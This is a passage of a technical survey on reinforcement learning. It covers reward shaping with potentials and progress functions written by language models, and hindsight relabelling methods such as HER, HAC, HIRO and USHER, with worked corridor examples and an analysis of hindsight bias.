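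2. While the robot carries the object, the code divides the remaining distance to the goal by the distance the object has already moved, when it should divide by the distance at the start. For an object that the robot has lifted by 1 cm and that is 30 cm from the goal, progress is $2 + 1 - 30 = -27$.
3. When the task is complete, the code returns 1. By its own logic it should return 4, and just before completion progress can be close to 3.

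The third mistake would produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw when they rewarded progress directly. An agent would receive a total reward of up to 900 for holding the object just short of the goal for 300 steps, but 300 for spending the same number of steps with the task complete. They do not say whether this code caused the fall in success.

With potential-based shaping, the same mistake does far less damage. The shaping term subtracts about 2 on the final step, before the bonus is added, but this only takes back potential that the agent collected on the way. The theorem requires the potential to be zero at a true ending, and this code returns 1, but if the attempt stops at success, the extra 1 just adds to the bonus. Potential left over at the time limit has little effect on the return calculated from the start of the attempt. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and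 colleagues used for one of their two learning algorithms, a potential of 3 after 500 steps adds only 0.02 to that return.

The second mistake breaks the condition that the potential is bounded, because progress falls without limit as the first lift gets smaller. In a finite attempt the terms still cancel, but the agent starts with a very low estimate of the value of lifting the object. It seems unlikely to learn quickly from this function, so the experiments may have used a better one.

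Zhang and colleagues' other learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.8, so the shaping reward can be negative even when the robot makes progress. A robot that stands still at a progress of 2 loses 0.4 at every step. To earn a positive shaping reward, it would have to get from 2 to above 2.5 in a single step. This does not affect which policy is best.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that shaping speeds up convergence, citing its equivalence to setting initial Q-values. Their proof covers table-based Q-learning, but both algorithms in the experiments use neural networks. Even with a table, this initialization helps only if the progress function resembles the true values. The evidence that PRM4RL learns faster therefore comes from the experiments.

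### Plans as potentials, and progress as a map

In an earlier system, described in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) had language models write ordered lists of subgoals for three grid games, which they call Household, Mario and Minecraft. They used the number of subgoals reached as the potential. Shaping with a complete list made Q-learning much faster in all three games, and even a list with one of the four or five subgoals helped.

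For smaller mazes, the models had to write every single move, which worked less well. Without help, they found a complete route only in an empty room. A checking program that rejected impossible moves improved the results, but even then only GPT-3.5 solved the maze with a key and a door. Shaping with an incomplete route did not help the agent. The four models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their trouble with small mazes is weak evidence about current models. The finding that partial lists of subgoals help but partial routes don't is more likely to hold, since a correct first subgoal is useful even if the rest of the plan is missing.

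For the subgoal lists, Bhambri and colleagues write the shaping reward as $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, although their discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The theorem requires $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so strictly it does not cover this case. In these games, a subgoal mostly stays achieved and lies on the way to the goal, so the agent has little opportunity to gain from the missing $\gamma$.

The maze version gives potentials to pairs of a state and an action, which raises another problem. Subtracting $\Phi(s, a)$ from the Q-values takes a different amount from each action and can change which one looks best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the correction, which is to add $\Phi(s, a)$ back when choosing an action. In their experiments, Bhambri and colleagues used a variant that compares each pair with the previous one:

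$$F_t = \Phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

From step $t$ onward, these rewards add up to $-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, apart from any potential left at the end. This sum does not depend on the agent's action at step $t$, so the variant needs no correction.

Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, used model-written progress functions without turning them into potentials. Their method, ProgressCounts, sorts states into about 1,000 bins by progress and rewards the agent for visiting bins it has rarely seen:

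$$R_t = r_t + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c}}$$

Here $r_t$ is the task's sparse reward, $c$ counts the visits to the bin that the agent has just entered, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The progress function indicates which differences between states matter. The bonus is not potential-based, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but the bonus shrinks as the counts grow. After 10,000 visits to a bin, it is a hundredth of its original size.

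On 20 simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, ProgressCounts succeeded 59% of the time. It did slightly better than Eureka, using four training runs per task where Eureka used 80. When Sarukkai and colleagues used progress directly as the reward, average success fell to 45%. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success fell from 83% to 0% on a task with a kettle, but rose from 76% to 88% on one of the catching tasks. The figures for using progress directly come from one training run per task, compared with five for the full method, so the differences on single tasks may be partly noise.

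The method also depends on how the bins divide up progress, which a fixed procedure normally determines. When GPT-4 Turbo chose the bins instead, it misestimated the range of several measurements, and success at swinging a cup into position fell from 97% to zero. A potential with the wrong range would leave the best policy unchanged, but it could slow learning just as badly. Zhang and colleagues did not include ProgressCounts in their comparison, so it remains open whether a model's progress function works better as a potential or as a map.

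## Three ways to rewrite stored experience

A learner can rewrite the reward $r^H_t$, the subgoal $g_t$ or the final goal $g^{\star}$ in a high-level transition $(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t, r^H_t, s_{t+k})$ stored in the replay buffer. Potential-based shaping changes only the reward, while other methods change the goals. Researchers call all three "relabelling", although each solves a different problem.

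The table applies the three rewrites to the failed attempt in the corridor, where the high level set cells 4, 8 and 12 as subgoals and the agent reached cells 3, 5 and 7. Each entry gives the state, final goal, subgoal, reward and next state, with the changes in bold. The new rewards are the shaping rewards for $\Phi = \text{cell}/12$.

| What changes | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–8 | Steps 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
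| Nothing | (0, 12, 4, 0, 3) | (3, 12, 8, 0, 5) | (5, 12, 12, 0, 7) |
| Reward | (0, 12, 4, **0.25**, 3) | (3, 12, 8, **0.17**, 5) | (5, 12, 12, **0.17**, 7) |
| Final goal | (0, **7**, 4, 0, 3) | (3, **7**, 8, 0, 5) | (5, **7**, 12, **1**, 7) |
| Subgoal | (0, 12, **3**, 0, 3) | (3, 12, **5**, 0, 5) | (5, 12, **7**, 0, 7) |

Rewriting the reward is useful when the reward function changes, for example because a language model has revised its code. It keeps the rewards of old transitions consistent with those of new ones but leaves the outdated next states in place. Singh and colleagues rewrite stored rewards using a function generated by a language model.

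### Changing the final goal

A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still found out how to hit a net that stands further to the right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this example to introduce a method of the same name, usually shortened to HER. It needs a goal-conditioned policy and a rule $m(s)$ that gives the goal achieved in any state. If a robot has to push a box to a target, $m(s)$ is the position of the box. The method has five steps:

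1. The agent pursues a goal $g$ for a whole attempt.
2. The learner stores every transition with $g$ and the reward for $g$.
3. It picks one or more goals $g'$ that the agent achieved during the attempt.
4. It stores each transition again with $g'$ in place of $g$ and recomputes the reward.
5. It trains on random samples from the buffer, which now holds both versions.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), which presents a newer hierarchical method, gives a formula for the fourth step. With the goal in second place, as in the corridor table, it is

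$$(s, g, a, r, s') \;\mapsto\; (s, g', a, r', s')$$

where $r'$ is the recomputed reward.

The goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds. A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 whatever the agent was trying to reach, so an off-policy learner can use the step for any goal. However, Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that, in random environments, HER can overestimate actions that succeeded by luck.

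Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of picking $g'$. The "final" strategy copies each transition once, using the goal achieved at the end of the attempt, so relabelled copies make up half of the buffer. The "future" strategy makes $n$ copies of each transition, with goals drawn at random from those the agent achieved later in the same attempt. Relabelled copies make up 80% of the buffer with $n = 4$ and 89% with $n = 8$. In the corridor, the high-level transition for steps 1–4 could get the goal 3, 5 or 7, while the one for steps 9–12 could get only 7. Two other strategies draw goals from anywhere in the attempt or from the whole of training. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) removes copies in which the agent had already achieved $g'$ before it acted, because they wrongly credit the action.

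The first test was a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string and the goal is a random target string. A standard learning algorithm solved it for strings of up to 13 bits. With HER, it solved strings of 50 bits, of which there are more than a quadrillion. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward was −1 at every step until the object was in place. Without HER the arm learned none of the three tasks, and with HER it learned all of them almost perfectly. (For the lifting task, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper.)

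The "future" strategy with 4 or 8 copies worked best and was the only one that came close to solving the sliding task. More than 8 copies hurt performance because too few transitions with the original goals were left. HER also helped when the target was the same in every attempt, although training on varied targets was faster. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to the box's observed position.

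Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance to the target, but the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction lowered the reward. These rewards replaced the reward for success instead of adding to it, so the experiment did not test shaping in the usual sense.

In the corridor, the "final" strategy changes the final goal from cell 12 to cell 7, so the last transition earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, the high level discounts by $0.99^4$ between choices, so the three choices are worth about 0.923, 0.961 and 1. If some of what the network learns about reaching cell 7 also applies to reaching cell 12, the high level can make progress on the original goal without ever having reached it.

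But the high level named cell 12 for steps 9–12, so training on the relabelled transition teaches it that naming 12 is an excellent way to reach cell 7. That was true with the slow low level that gathered the data. A perfect low level would reach cell 7 after two steps and, unless the attempt stopped there, continue to cell 9.

So HER addresses the sparse reward but not the non-stationarity. It can even make old transitions less accurate. With the original goal of 12, only the stored next states were out of date. Changing the goal to 7 makes the stored reward of 0 out of date as well, because a perfect low level that set out from cell 3 towards cell 8 would end in cell 7 and earn 1.

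### Replacing the subgoal with the state reached

A subgoal is a goal for the low level and an action for the high level. Changing subgoal 4 to 3 in the low level's transitions is therefore ordinary HER, since the agent missed cell 4 but reached cell 3. Making the same change in a high-level transition replaces the action that the high level chose.

Levy and colleagues make both changes in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). When the low level misses its subgoal, HAC replaces the subgoal in the stored high-level transition with the state the agent reached. In the corridor, subgoals 4, 8 and 12 become 3, 5 and 7. In every such transition, the agent reaches exactly the cell named as the subgoal, so the high level can train as if the low level had finished learning. This stops next states from changing as the low-level policy is updated or adds random noise to its actions to explore.

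A perfect low level might have taken a different route to cell 3, and the reward along that route is unknown. HAC's high-level reward therefore depends only on the state reached and the final goal. It is 0 if the choice ended at the goal and −1 otherwise. HAC thus handles changing next states but not changing rewards. It does not suit a task with a penalty for energy use, where the total reward depends on the route the low level takes.

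After replacing the subgoals, HAC also changes the final goals. With the final goal changed to 7, the transition for steps 9–12 becomes (5, 7, 7, 0, 7), where a reward of 0 now means success. The oddity is gone because naming cell 7 as the subgoal now leads to cell 7.

### Why HAC penalises missed subgoals

Replacing subgoals creates a new problem because every subgoal in the rewritten transitions is one that the agent reached within $k$ steps. The high level therefore never learns what happens when it chooses a more distant one. The network still assigns values to distant subgoals, and these can be far too high. If the agent is in cell 5 and the final goal is cell 12, for example, cell 7 is a better subgoal than cell 6, and a network might well extend this pattern to cell 12. When Levy and colleagues trained agents on rewritten transitions without any correction, the high level always learned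 to choose subgoals that the low level could not reach in time.

HAC therefore tests some of its subgoals, at a rate of 30% in the experiments. During a test, the low level follows its current policy without exploration noise. If it misses the subgoal, HAC stores an extra transition with the original subgoal, a reward of $-k$ and no credit for anything that happens afterwards. In the corridor, the penalty is −4, while a failed attempt with three choices otherwise earns −3, so a subgoal that is always out of reach gets a lower value than any choice the agent can carry out.

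The tests also penalise subgoals that the low level has not yet learned to reach, such as cell 4 from cell 0. Without discounting, the route through cells 4 and 8 is worth −2. If one in ten of the stored transitions for choosing cell 4 is a penalty, the estimated value of that choice is $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-4) = -2.2$. Choosing cell 3 first is worth −3, because the agent then cannot reach cell 12 in three choices. The high level still correctly chooses cell 4, but it would not if many more of the stored transitions were penalties.

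Levy and colleagues also tried penalising every missed subgoal, including those missed while the low level was exploring, and the agents did significantly worse. This is probably because noise makes distant subgoals easier to miss, so the high level learns to set only nearby ones and needs more of them. The version of HAC for small, discrete problems needs no tests, because it starts every value so low that the high level favours a subgoal only after the agent has reached it.

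In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, two-level HAC agents learned much better than single-level agents with HER, and three-level agents did better still.

### Choosing the subgoal that best explains the old actions

Nachum and colleagues keep the high level in step with the low level as it is now instead of a perfect one. Their method, HIRO, stores the individual actions along with each high-level transition. When the low level has changed, HIRO looks for the subgoal that would make the new low level most likely to repeat the old actions:

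$$\tilde{g}_t = \arg\max_{g} \prod_{i=t}^{t+k-1} \pi_L(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

For a robot with continuous actions, such as joint torques, this amounts to minimising the squared difference between the old actions and those the current low level would choose for $g$. Searching all possible subgoals would take too long, so HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the state the agent reached, and eight random points around that state.

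Suppose the current low level has a fault and always stops one cell short of its subgoal. In steps 5–8, the high level sent the agent towards cell 8, but the agent moved right twice from cell 3 and then stood still in cell 5. The current low level would do the same if its subgoal were cell 6, so HIRO changes the subgoal to 6. HAC would change it to 5, which is correct only for a low level without the fault. If training later removes the fault, HIRO will also change the subgoal to 5.

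HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make the current low level repeat the whole sequence of old actions, so it can keep the rewards that the agent collected along the way. This addresses drift in both the next state and the reward, and it allows HIRO to work with tasks that HAC's reward excludes. The correction is only approximate, however, because such a subgoal may not exist.

This can happen even in the corridor. Suppose that in steps 1–4 the agent moved right twice, paused in cell 2 and moved right again to cell 3. The current low level steps towards its subgoal with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put. Its probability of repeating this sequence is $0.95^3 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$ for subgoal 3, and the same for subgoal 4 or any cell beyond it, so there is no reason for HIRO to change the original subgoal of 4. The stored next state remains cell 3, although with subgoal 4 the current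 low level would reach cell 4 81% of the time. Changing the subgoal to 3, as HAC does, would be much more accurate, since the current low level would then reach cell 3 within four steps almost 99% of the time.

Nachum and colleagues considered an unbiased alternative, which keeps the original subgoal and weights each transition by how much more or less likely the old actions have become:

$$w_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+k-1} \frac{\pi_L^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_t)}{\pi_L^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_t)}$$

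The weights vary too much to be useful. If the low level's chance of stepping towards its subgoal rises from 0.75 to 0.95, four such steps in a row get a weight of about 2.6, while four pauses get 0.0016. Longer intervals and continuous actions increase the spread.

### Two comparisons that point in opposite directions

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot for ten million steps. The best policies reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts, pushed a block out of the way in 92%, and crossed a chasm by pushing a block into it in 66%. Agents that trained on the old transitions without any correction did quite well but fell clearly behind on the two tasks with blocks. A third option was to train the low level first and then freeze it, which removes the non-stationarity altogether. Agents with a frozen low level did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the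 low level has to keep learning as the robot gets to new places. They did better than HIRO on a simpler task of gathering apples, which Nachum and colleagues took as a sign that their correction could be improved.

They also tried a variant that replaced each subgoal with a random point very close to the state the agent reached, which is nearly what HAC does. Success fell to 0% in the maze, 56% with the first block and 1% at the chasm. However, Levy and colleagues found that HAC significantly outperformed HIRO on three other tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking to a target with a four-legged robot.

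The two results are compatible. The variant in Nachum and colleagues' experiment had no penalty for missed subgoals, and Levy and colleagues found that HAC learned to set unreachable subgoals without that penalty. Unlike HIRO, HAC also rewrites final goals, which is a large advantage when rewards are sparse. Neither experiment changed only HAC's rule for rewriting subgoals, so the results do not show which rule is better.

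When Nachum and colleagues added low-level goal relabelling to HIRO, it learned faster at first and then its performance levelled off early. However, they sampled the new goals at random, and random goals were the weakest choice in the HER experiments.

### HIRO and HAC in recent work

Researchers still use HIRO's correction. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, applies it to robots navigating mazes. But Klissarov and colleagues conclude in their survey that theoretical and experimental understanding of non-stationarity in hierarchical agents remains limited.

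Even the best candidate subgoal rarely reproduces the old actions exactly. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that a slightly different first action leads to a slightly different next state, and these errors build up over the $k$ steps. Its method learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what the current low level would do with each candidate.

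Liu and Jing identified a different weakness in HIRO-style relabelling. Only 27.9% of the transitions in the agents they examined kept their original subgoal, so the high level mostly learned about subgoals it had not chosen. If HIRO changes the subgoal from 12 to 7 in the transition for steps 9–12, that transition cannot correct the estimated value of choosing 12 from cell 5. HAC has the same problem and uses its penalties to address it.

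Liu and Jing's method, HTB, fills it by learning from single steps. It estimates $V_j(s, g)$, the return to expect when the agent has $j$ steps left to pursue subgoal $g$. Leaving out the final goal and the end of the attempt, the value of an individual action $a$ is

$$Q_j(s, g, a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + V_{j-1}(s', g)\,\right] & \text{if } j > 1 \\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, V_k(s', g_{\text{new}})\,\right] & \text{if } j = 1 \end{cases}$$

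where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the subgoal that the high level would choose next. $V_j(s, g)$ is the value of the action that the current low level would take. In the corridor, an old step from cell 5 to cell 6 is still accurate however much the low level has changed. The learner combines it with its current estimate for cell 6, with three steps left and the subgoal still at 12. In this way an old transition updates the value of the subgoal that the high level really named. HTB gives these single-step updates a weight of 5% and keeps sums of rewards over several steps, with HIRO's relabelling as an option, for the other 95%.

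On the chasm task, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of attempts after ten million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO. On the block-pushing task, the figures were 14.0% and 0.0%, but with five runs per method, that difference could be due to chance. Nachum and colleagues had reported 66% and 92% for HIRO on tasks of the same design, although they counted the best policy found during training. Much of HTB's lead may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

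In the same experiments, relabelling itself sometimes lowered success. On a sparse-reward task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, HTB succeeded in 32.4% of attempts with relabelling and 96.1% without it. Across the weights Liu and Jing tried on the reaching tasks, average success was higher without relabelling in 60 of 64 settings. On the two block tasks, relabelling helped at some weights and hurt at others.

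## When a relabelled transition is a valid training signal

A relabelled transition is valid if it could equally well have come from an attempt at the new goal. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the learner later changes the goal to $g'$. Among all training transitions with this state, action and new goal, the next states should be distributed as they are in the environment:

$$\mu(s' \mid s, a, g') = p(s' \mid s, a)$$

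Here $\mu$ is the distribution in the training data and $p$ is the environment's own. The reward must also be the one that an agent pursuing $g'$ would have received. A learner can rely on relabelled transitions under four conditions:

1. The goal does not affect how the environment responds to an action.
2. The learner can compute the reward for the new goal from what it has stored.
3. The learning method can use actions that a policy pursuing the new goal would not have chosen.
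4. The choice of the new goal does not favour lucky outcomes.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states the first three conditions when it introduces relabelling. The fourth is easier to miss, and HER violates it whenever outcomes are random.

### The environment's response and the new reward

The first condition is visible in the formula for the probability of a whole attempt, which Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, write as

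$$p(\tau \mid g) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The goal $g$ appears only in the policy. Suppose instead that the corridor has a door between cells 7 and 8 that opens only for agents whose goal is cell 12. An agent with goal 12 walks through it and stops in cell 9. Relabelling this attempt with goal 9 teaches the agent that it can walk from cell 7 to cell 9 when its goal is 9, but the door would have stayed shut for that goal. The same problem arises when a robot announces its destination and people step aside in response. One remedy is to store the announced destination as part of the state and keep it unchanged when relabelling the goal.

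The second condition fails for a goal such as "reach cell 7 using little energy" if nobody recorded the energy. A two-level agent can lose the necessary information even for simple goals. Suppose the low-level policy moves the agent from cell 5 through 6 to 7 and back to 5 in four steps. The high-level transition contains only the first and last cells, so it doesn't show that the agent would have earned a reward for visiting cell 7.

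### Actions chosen for a different goal

An agent heading for cell 12 usually acts differently from one heading for cell 7, so relabelling its experience with a different goal makes the data off-policy. One-step Q-learning can use such data, but many methods sum several stored rewards before adding a value estimate, and those rewards depend on actions chosen for the original goal.

Suppose the agent moves right from cell 5 to cell 6, pauses for two steps and then moves to cell 7. The learner relabels the attempt with goal 7 and assigns a reward of −1 to each step, except for 0 on the step that reaches the goal, without discounting. Moving right from cell 5 has a value of −1, since the next step can reach the goal. With correct value estimates, a one-step update gives this value, but a three-step update gives −3 because it includes the rewards for two pauses that a policy aiming for cell 7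 would not make.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derive the size of this error for $n$ steps and a deterministic policy $\pi$:

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \gamma^i \left[\,Q(s_{t+i}, \pi(s_{t+i}, g'), g') - Q(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, g')\,\right]$$

Each term is the loss from taking the old action instead of the current policy's choice. In the example, each pause loses 1, so $B = 2$. In simulated tasks with robot arms and hands, adding up relabelled rewards over many steps clearly lowered performance.

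The usual correction weights old actions by how likely the current policy is to repeat them. With continuous actions and a deterministic policy, that likelihood is almost always zero, so the correction discards everything after the first step. Yang and colleagues offer two alternatives. MHER($\lambda$) averages the estimates $y^{(i)}$ for 1 to $n$ steps, with decreasing weights:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda^i\, y^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda^i}$$

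With their settings of $\lambda = 0.7$ and $n = 3$, the estimate in the example becomes −1.77, which is closer to −1 but still too low. MMHER instead learns a model of the environment and simulates what the current policy would do after the stored next state. A perfect model would remove the error, but a learned model has errors of its own, which build up over the simulated steps, so MMHER averages the result with the one-step estimate.

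Both methods learned faster than HER on eight robot tasks. MHER($\lambda$) did better on most of the arm tasks and MMHER on the hand tasks, where the error from old actions is larger. Both still start from the stored next state, so neither helps if the agent reached that state by luck.

Policy-gradient methods need a stronger correction. They adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises its expected return, and normally learn only from the current policy's attempts at the goal in question. Rauber and colleagues let them use attempts at an original goal $g$ to learn about $g'$ by multiplying the reward at step $t'$ by

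$$\prod_{k=1}^{t'-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)}$$

If an agent walks from cell 4 towards cell 12 and the new goal is cell 8, the weight up to cell 8 is about 1, because the policy would take the same steps for either goal. Other weights can be very large. Suppose the policy steps towards its goal 90% of the time and away from it 5% of the time. If the agent is aiming for cell 12 but moves from cell 4 to cell 0 in four steps, the weight for goal 0 is $(0.9/0.05)^4 = 18^4 = 104{,}976$.

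Rauber and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased, but it made learning unstable in their first experiments, probably because the weights vary so much. They then divided each weight by the total for a batch of attempts, which introduces an error that vanishes as the batch grows. They simplified this version in their experiments, partly by using only some of the goals that earned a reward in each attempt, because the amount of computation grows with the number of goals.

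The simplified method solved a 16-bit version of the bit-flipping puzzle, while ordinary policy gradients did no better than chance. It also learned to push a block with a simulated arm. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 16 attempts per batch and only three goals per attempt, it learned faster than the ordinary method at first but ended with a worse policy.

### Why a deterministic environment is safe

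HER picks the new goal after seeing what happened. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state. A step right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4, so knowing that the agent later reached cell 7 adds no information about that step.

Blier and Ollivier turned this argument into a theorem. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and that its exploration policy has some chance of trying any action in any state, so that training covers every combination of state, action and goal. Under these conditions, HER's average update is a correct Q-learning step, just as it would be without relabelling. If the number of states is finite, HER settles only at the true optimal Q-function. The theorem covers only the updates, so a neural network trained on them can still fail for other reasons.

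### The jump that looks like a good plan

In their second theorem, Blier and Ollivier add one action to any environment with finitely many states. The action sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there. They proved that HER then overestimates the value of this action for every goal, from every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. The proof assumes that exploration can reach every state and try every action.

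Take ten cells and a reward of 1, paid once, for reaching the goal. A jump reaches any given cell with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.1. Wherever the agent lands, though, HER can relabel the attempt with that cell as the goal and record a success. Suppose the original goals are spread evenly over the cells, the agent jumps equally often for each of them, and a share $\rho$ of the training transitions is relabelled. The estimated value of the jump is then

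$$(1 - \rho) \times 0.1 + \rho \times 1$$

With half of the data relabelled, the jump's estimated value is 0.55. Suppose the agent can also reach the goal every time by walking, and that discounting reduces the value of this route to 0.5, roughly the value of a seven- or eight-step walk at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent will prefer the jump and succeed in one attempt out of ten, even though walking would always succeed. Relabelling doesn't raise the estimate for walking, because every walk already reaches the goal.

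Collecting more data doesn't help, since the estimate converges to 0.55. Relabelling more often doesn't help either. With four relabelled copies for every original, a common setting for HER, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the jump's estimated value is 0.82, higher than the 0.81 for a sure three-step walk.

Blier and Ollivier observed this effect, called hindsight bias, in a simulated four-dimensional space where every move had some random noise. When they added the jump, HER learned to take it every time and failed, while Q-learning without relabelling learned the task. Without the jump, HER learned faster than all the other methods despite the noise. Randomness seems to seriously harm HER mainly when the agent can choose between a gamble and a slower but safer route.

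### Correcting for luck

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, calculate how far relabelling distorts the data. Let $f(g' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the learner will pick $g'$ as the new goal after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $f(g' \mid s')$ be that probability once the next state is known. In simplified notation, the relabelled transitions follow

$$\mu(s' \mid s, a, g') = \frac{f(g' \mid s')}{f(g' \mid s, a)}\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

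This is Bayes' rule. For a jump that lands in the new goal, the fraction is $1/0.1 = 10$, so this outcome appears ten times too often. In a deterministic environment, the fraction is always 1. An earlier correction, BHER, assumed that the next state is independent of the new goal, but Schramm and colleagues point out that this cannot be true when the learner picks the goal from the states that followed.

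USHER mixes relabelled goals with goals drawn evenly from the whole goal space, then gives each transition the weight

$$W = \frac{f(g' \mid s, a)}{(1 - \rho)\, f(g' \mid s, a) + \rho\, f(g' \mid s')}$$

where $\rho$ is again the relabelled share. With $\rho = 0.5$, jumps that land in the goal get a weight of $0.1/0.55 = 0.18$ and all other jumps a weight of 2. The weighted success rate is $0.55 \times 0.18 = 0.1$, which is correct. The random goals are necessary because relabelling alone never produces a jump that missed its goal, so there would be no failures to weight.

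In practice, a neural network has to learn the probabilities $f$. These depend on the policy's goal and the number of steps left, so USHER stores that goal separately from the goal used to compute the reward. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

Schramm and colleagues also limit how much the weights can vary. Performance was best when the weights stayed between about 0.77 and 1.3, but such a narrow range corrects only part of a large bias. In the ten-cell example, it would lower the estimate for the jump from 0.55 only to 0.42. The agent would then prefer the sure route worth 0.5, but it would still choose the jump over a sure route worth 0.4.

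The experiments included more realistic gambles than the jump. A simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A robot that threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On a wheeled robot choosing between a short route that was sometimes blocked and a longer one, USHER succeeded nearly 100% of the time in simulation and HER about 50%. On the physical robot, USHER reached six goals out of ten and HER reached four, too few trials to show a difference. On three deterministic arm tasks, USHER performed as well as HER, so the correction did not make learning noticeably slower.

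USHER's proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The throwing task breaks this assumption, because the wind stays the same for a whole attempt and the robot cannot observe it. USHER still worked there, but it underestimated its rewards.

Blier and Ollivier avoid the bias without any weights. They shrink the region that counts as reaching the goal to a single point and raise the reward to compensate. An agent would almost never hit such a point by chance, but the learner doesn't have to wait for that, because it knows which goal each state achieves. If $m(s)$ is that goal, their method, δ-DQN, makes two updates for each transition:

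$$q(s, a, m(s)) \leftarrow q(s, a, m(s)) + \alpha$$

$$q(s, a, g) \leftarrow q(s, a, g) + \alpha\left[\gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a', g) - q(s, a, g)\right]$$

The first update adds the reward for the goal the agent is at. The second propagates values back from the next state, for a goal $g$ that the learner draws independently of the outcome. After a jump in the ten-cell example, nine out of ten draws are therefore goals the agent missed. The values $q$ are on a different scale from ordinary Q-values but rank the actions the same way.

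δ-DQN learns slowly and unreliably, because information about a goal spreads to other states only when the learner samples that goal, and the network has to represent very high values near a goal and low ones everywhere else. δ-DQN handled the random jump, but it failed to learn to push a block with a simulated arm, which HER learns easily. It also failed in the noisy space when the space had more than 15 dimensions.

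The exact form of hindsight policy gradients should also avoid this bias. It evaluates every attempt against every possible goal, so the goals that a jump missed count as zeros and the jump's average success comes out at 0.1. Blier and Ollivier write that the method has a bias similar to HER's, but this can be true only of the simplified versions, because the proof by Rauber and colleagues allows random transitions.

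### Imitating relabelled successes

Some methods skip Q-values and train the policy to copy the actions that led to success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds this approach in many areas, including language-model training, where a model learns from its own chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Relabelling turns every attempt into a success at reaching some goal, so the policy learns those actions as the right way to reach it.

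Lucky successes mislead such a policy too. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a game with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that can win or lose. If a gamble can give more than 1, a policy that copies the actions that led to the best results learns to gamble. In the paper's version of Connect Four, the agent can always win by playing well, but can win sooner by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column if the opponent fails to block. Copying the quickest wins teaches the agent to rely on that rare mistake.

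Relabelling also causes a separate problem, which Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, trace to the mixing of experience from different goals. They show that imitation with relabelling produces the policy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto Q(s, a, g)\, \beta(a \mid s)$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the average of the old policies for all goals. Multiplying by $Q$ improves a policy, but averaging first can make it worse.

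In the ten-cell example, the two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose each walk to a cell counts as a single choice and, whatever its goal, the agent jumps half the time and walks to the goal half the time. It succeeds in 55% of attempts. Of all its attempts, 5% end in cell 4 after a jump and another 5% after a walk. A policy that copies the attempts ending in cell 4 will therefore jump half the time when sent there. Repeating the process leaves the success rate at 55%.

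Copying only attempts that reached their original goal would do better. Among attempts sent to cell 4 that arrived there, only one in eleven used a jump, so the new policy would succeed about 92% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues get the same improvement from relabelled data by learning the average policy too and dividing it out:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\; \beta(a \mid s, g)$$

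The proof that repeating this correction leads to a nearly optimal policy also requires discarding relabelled attempts that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or much less likely to make. This step was not needed in practice.

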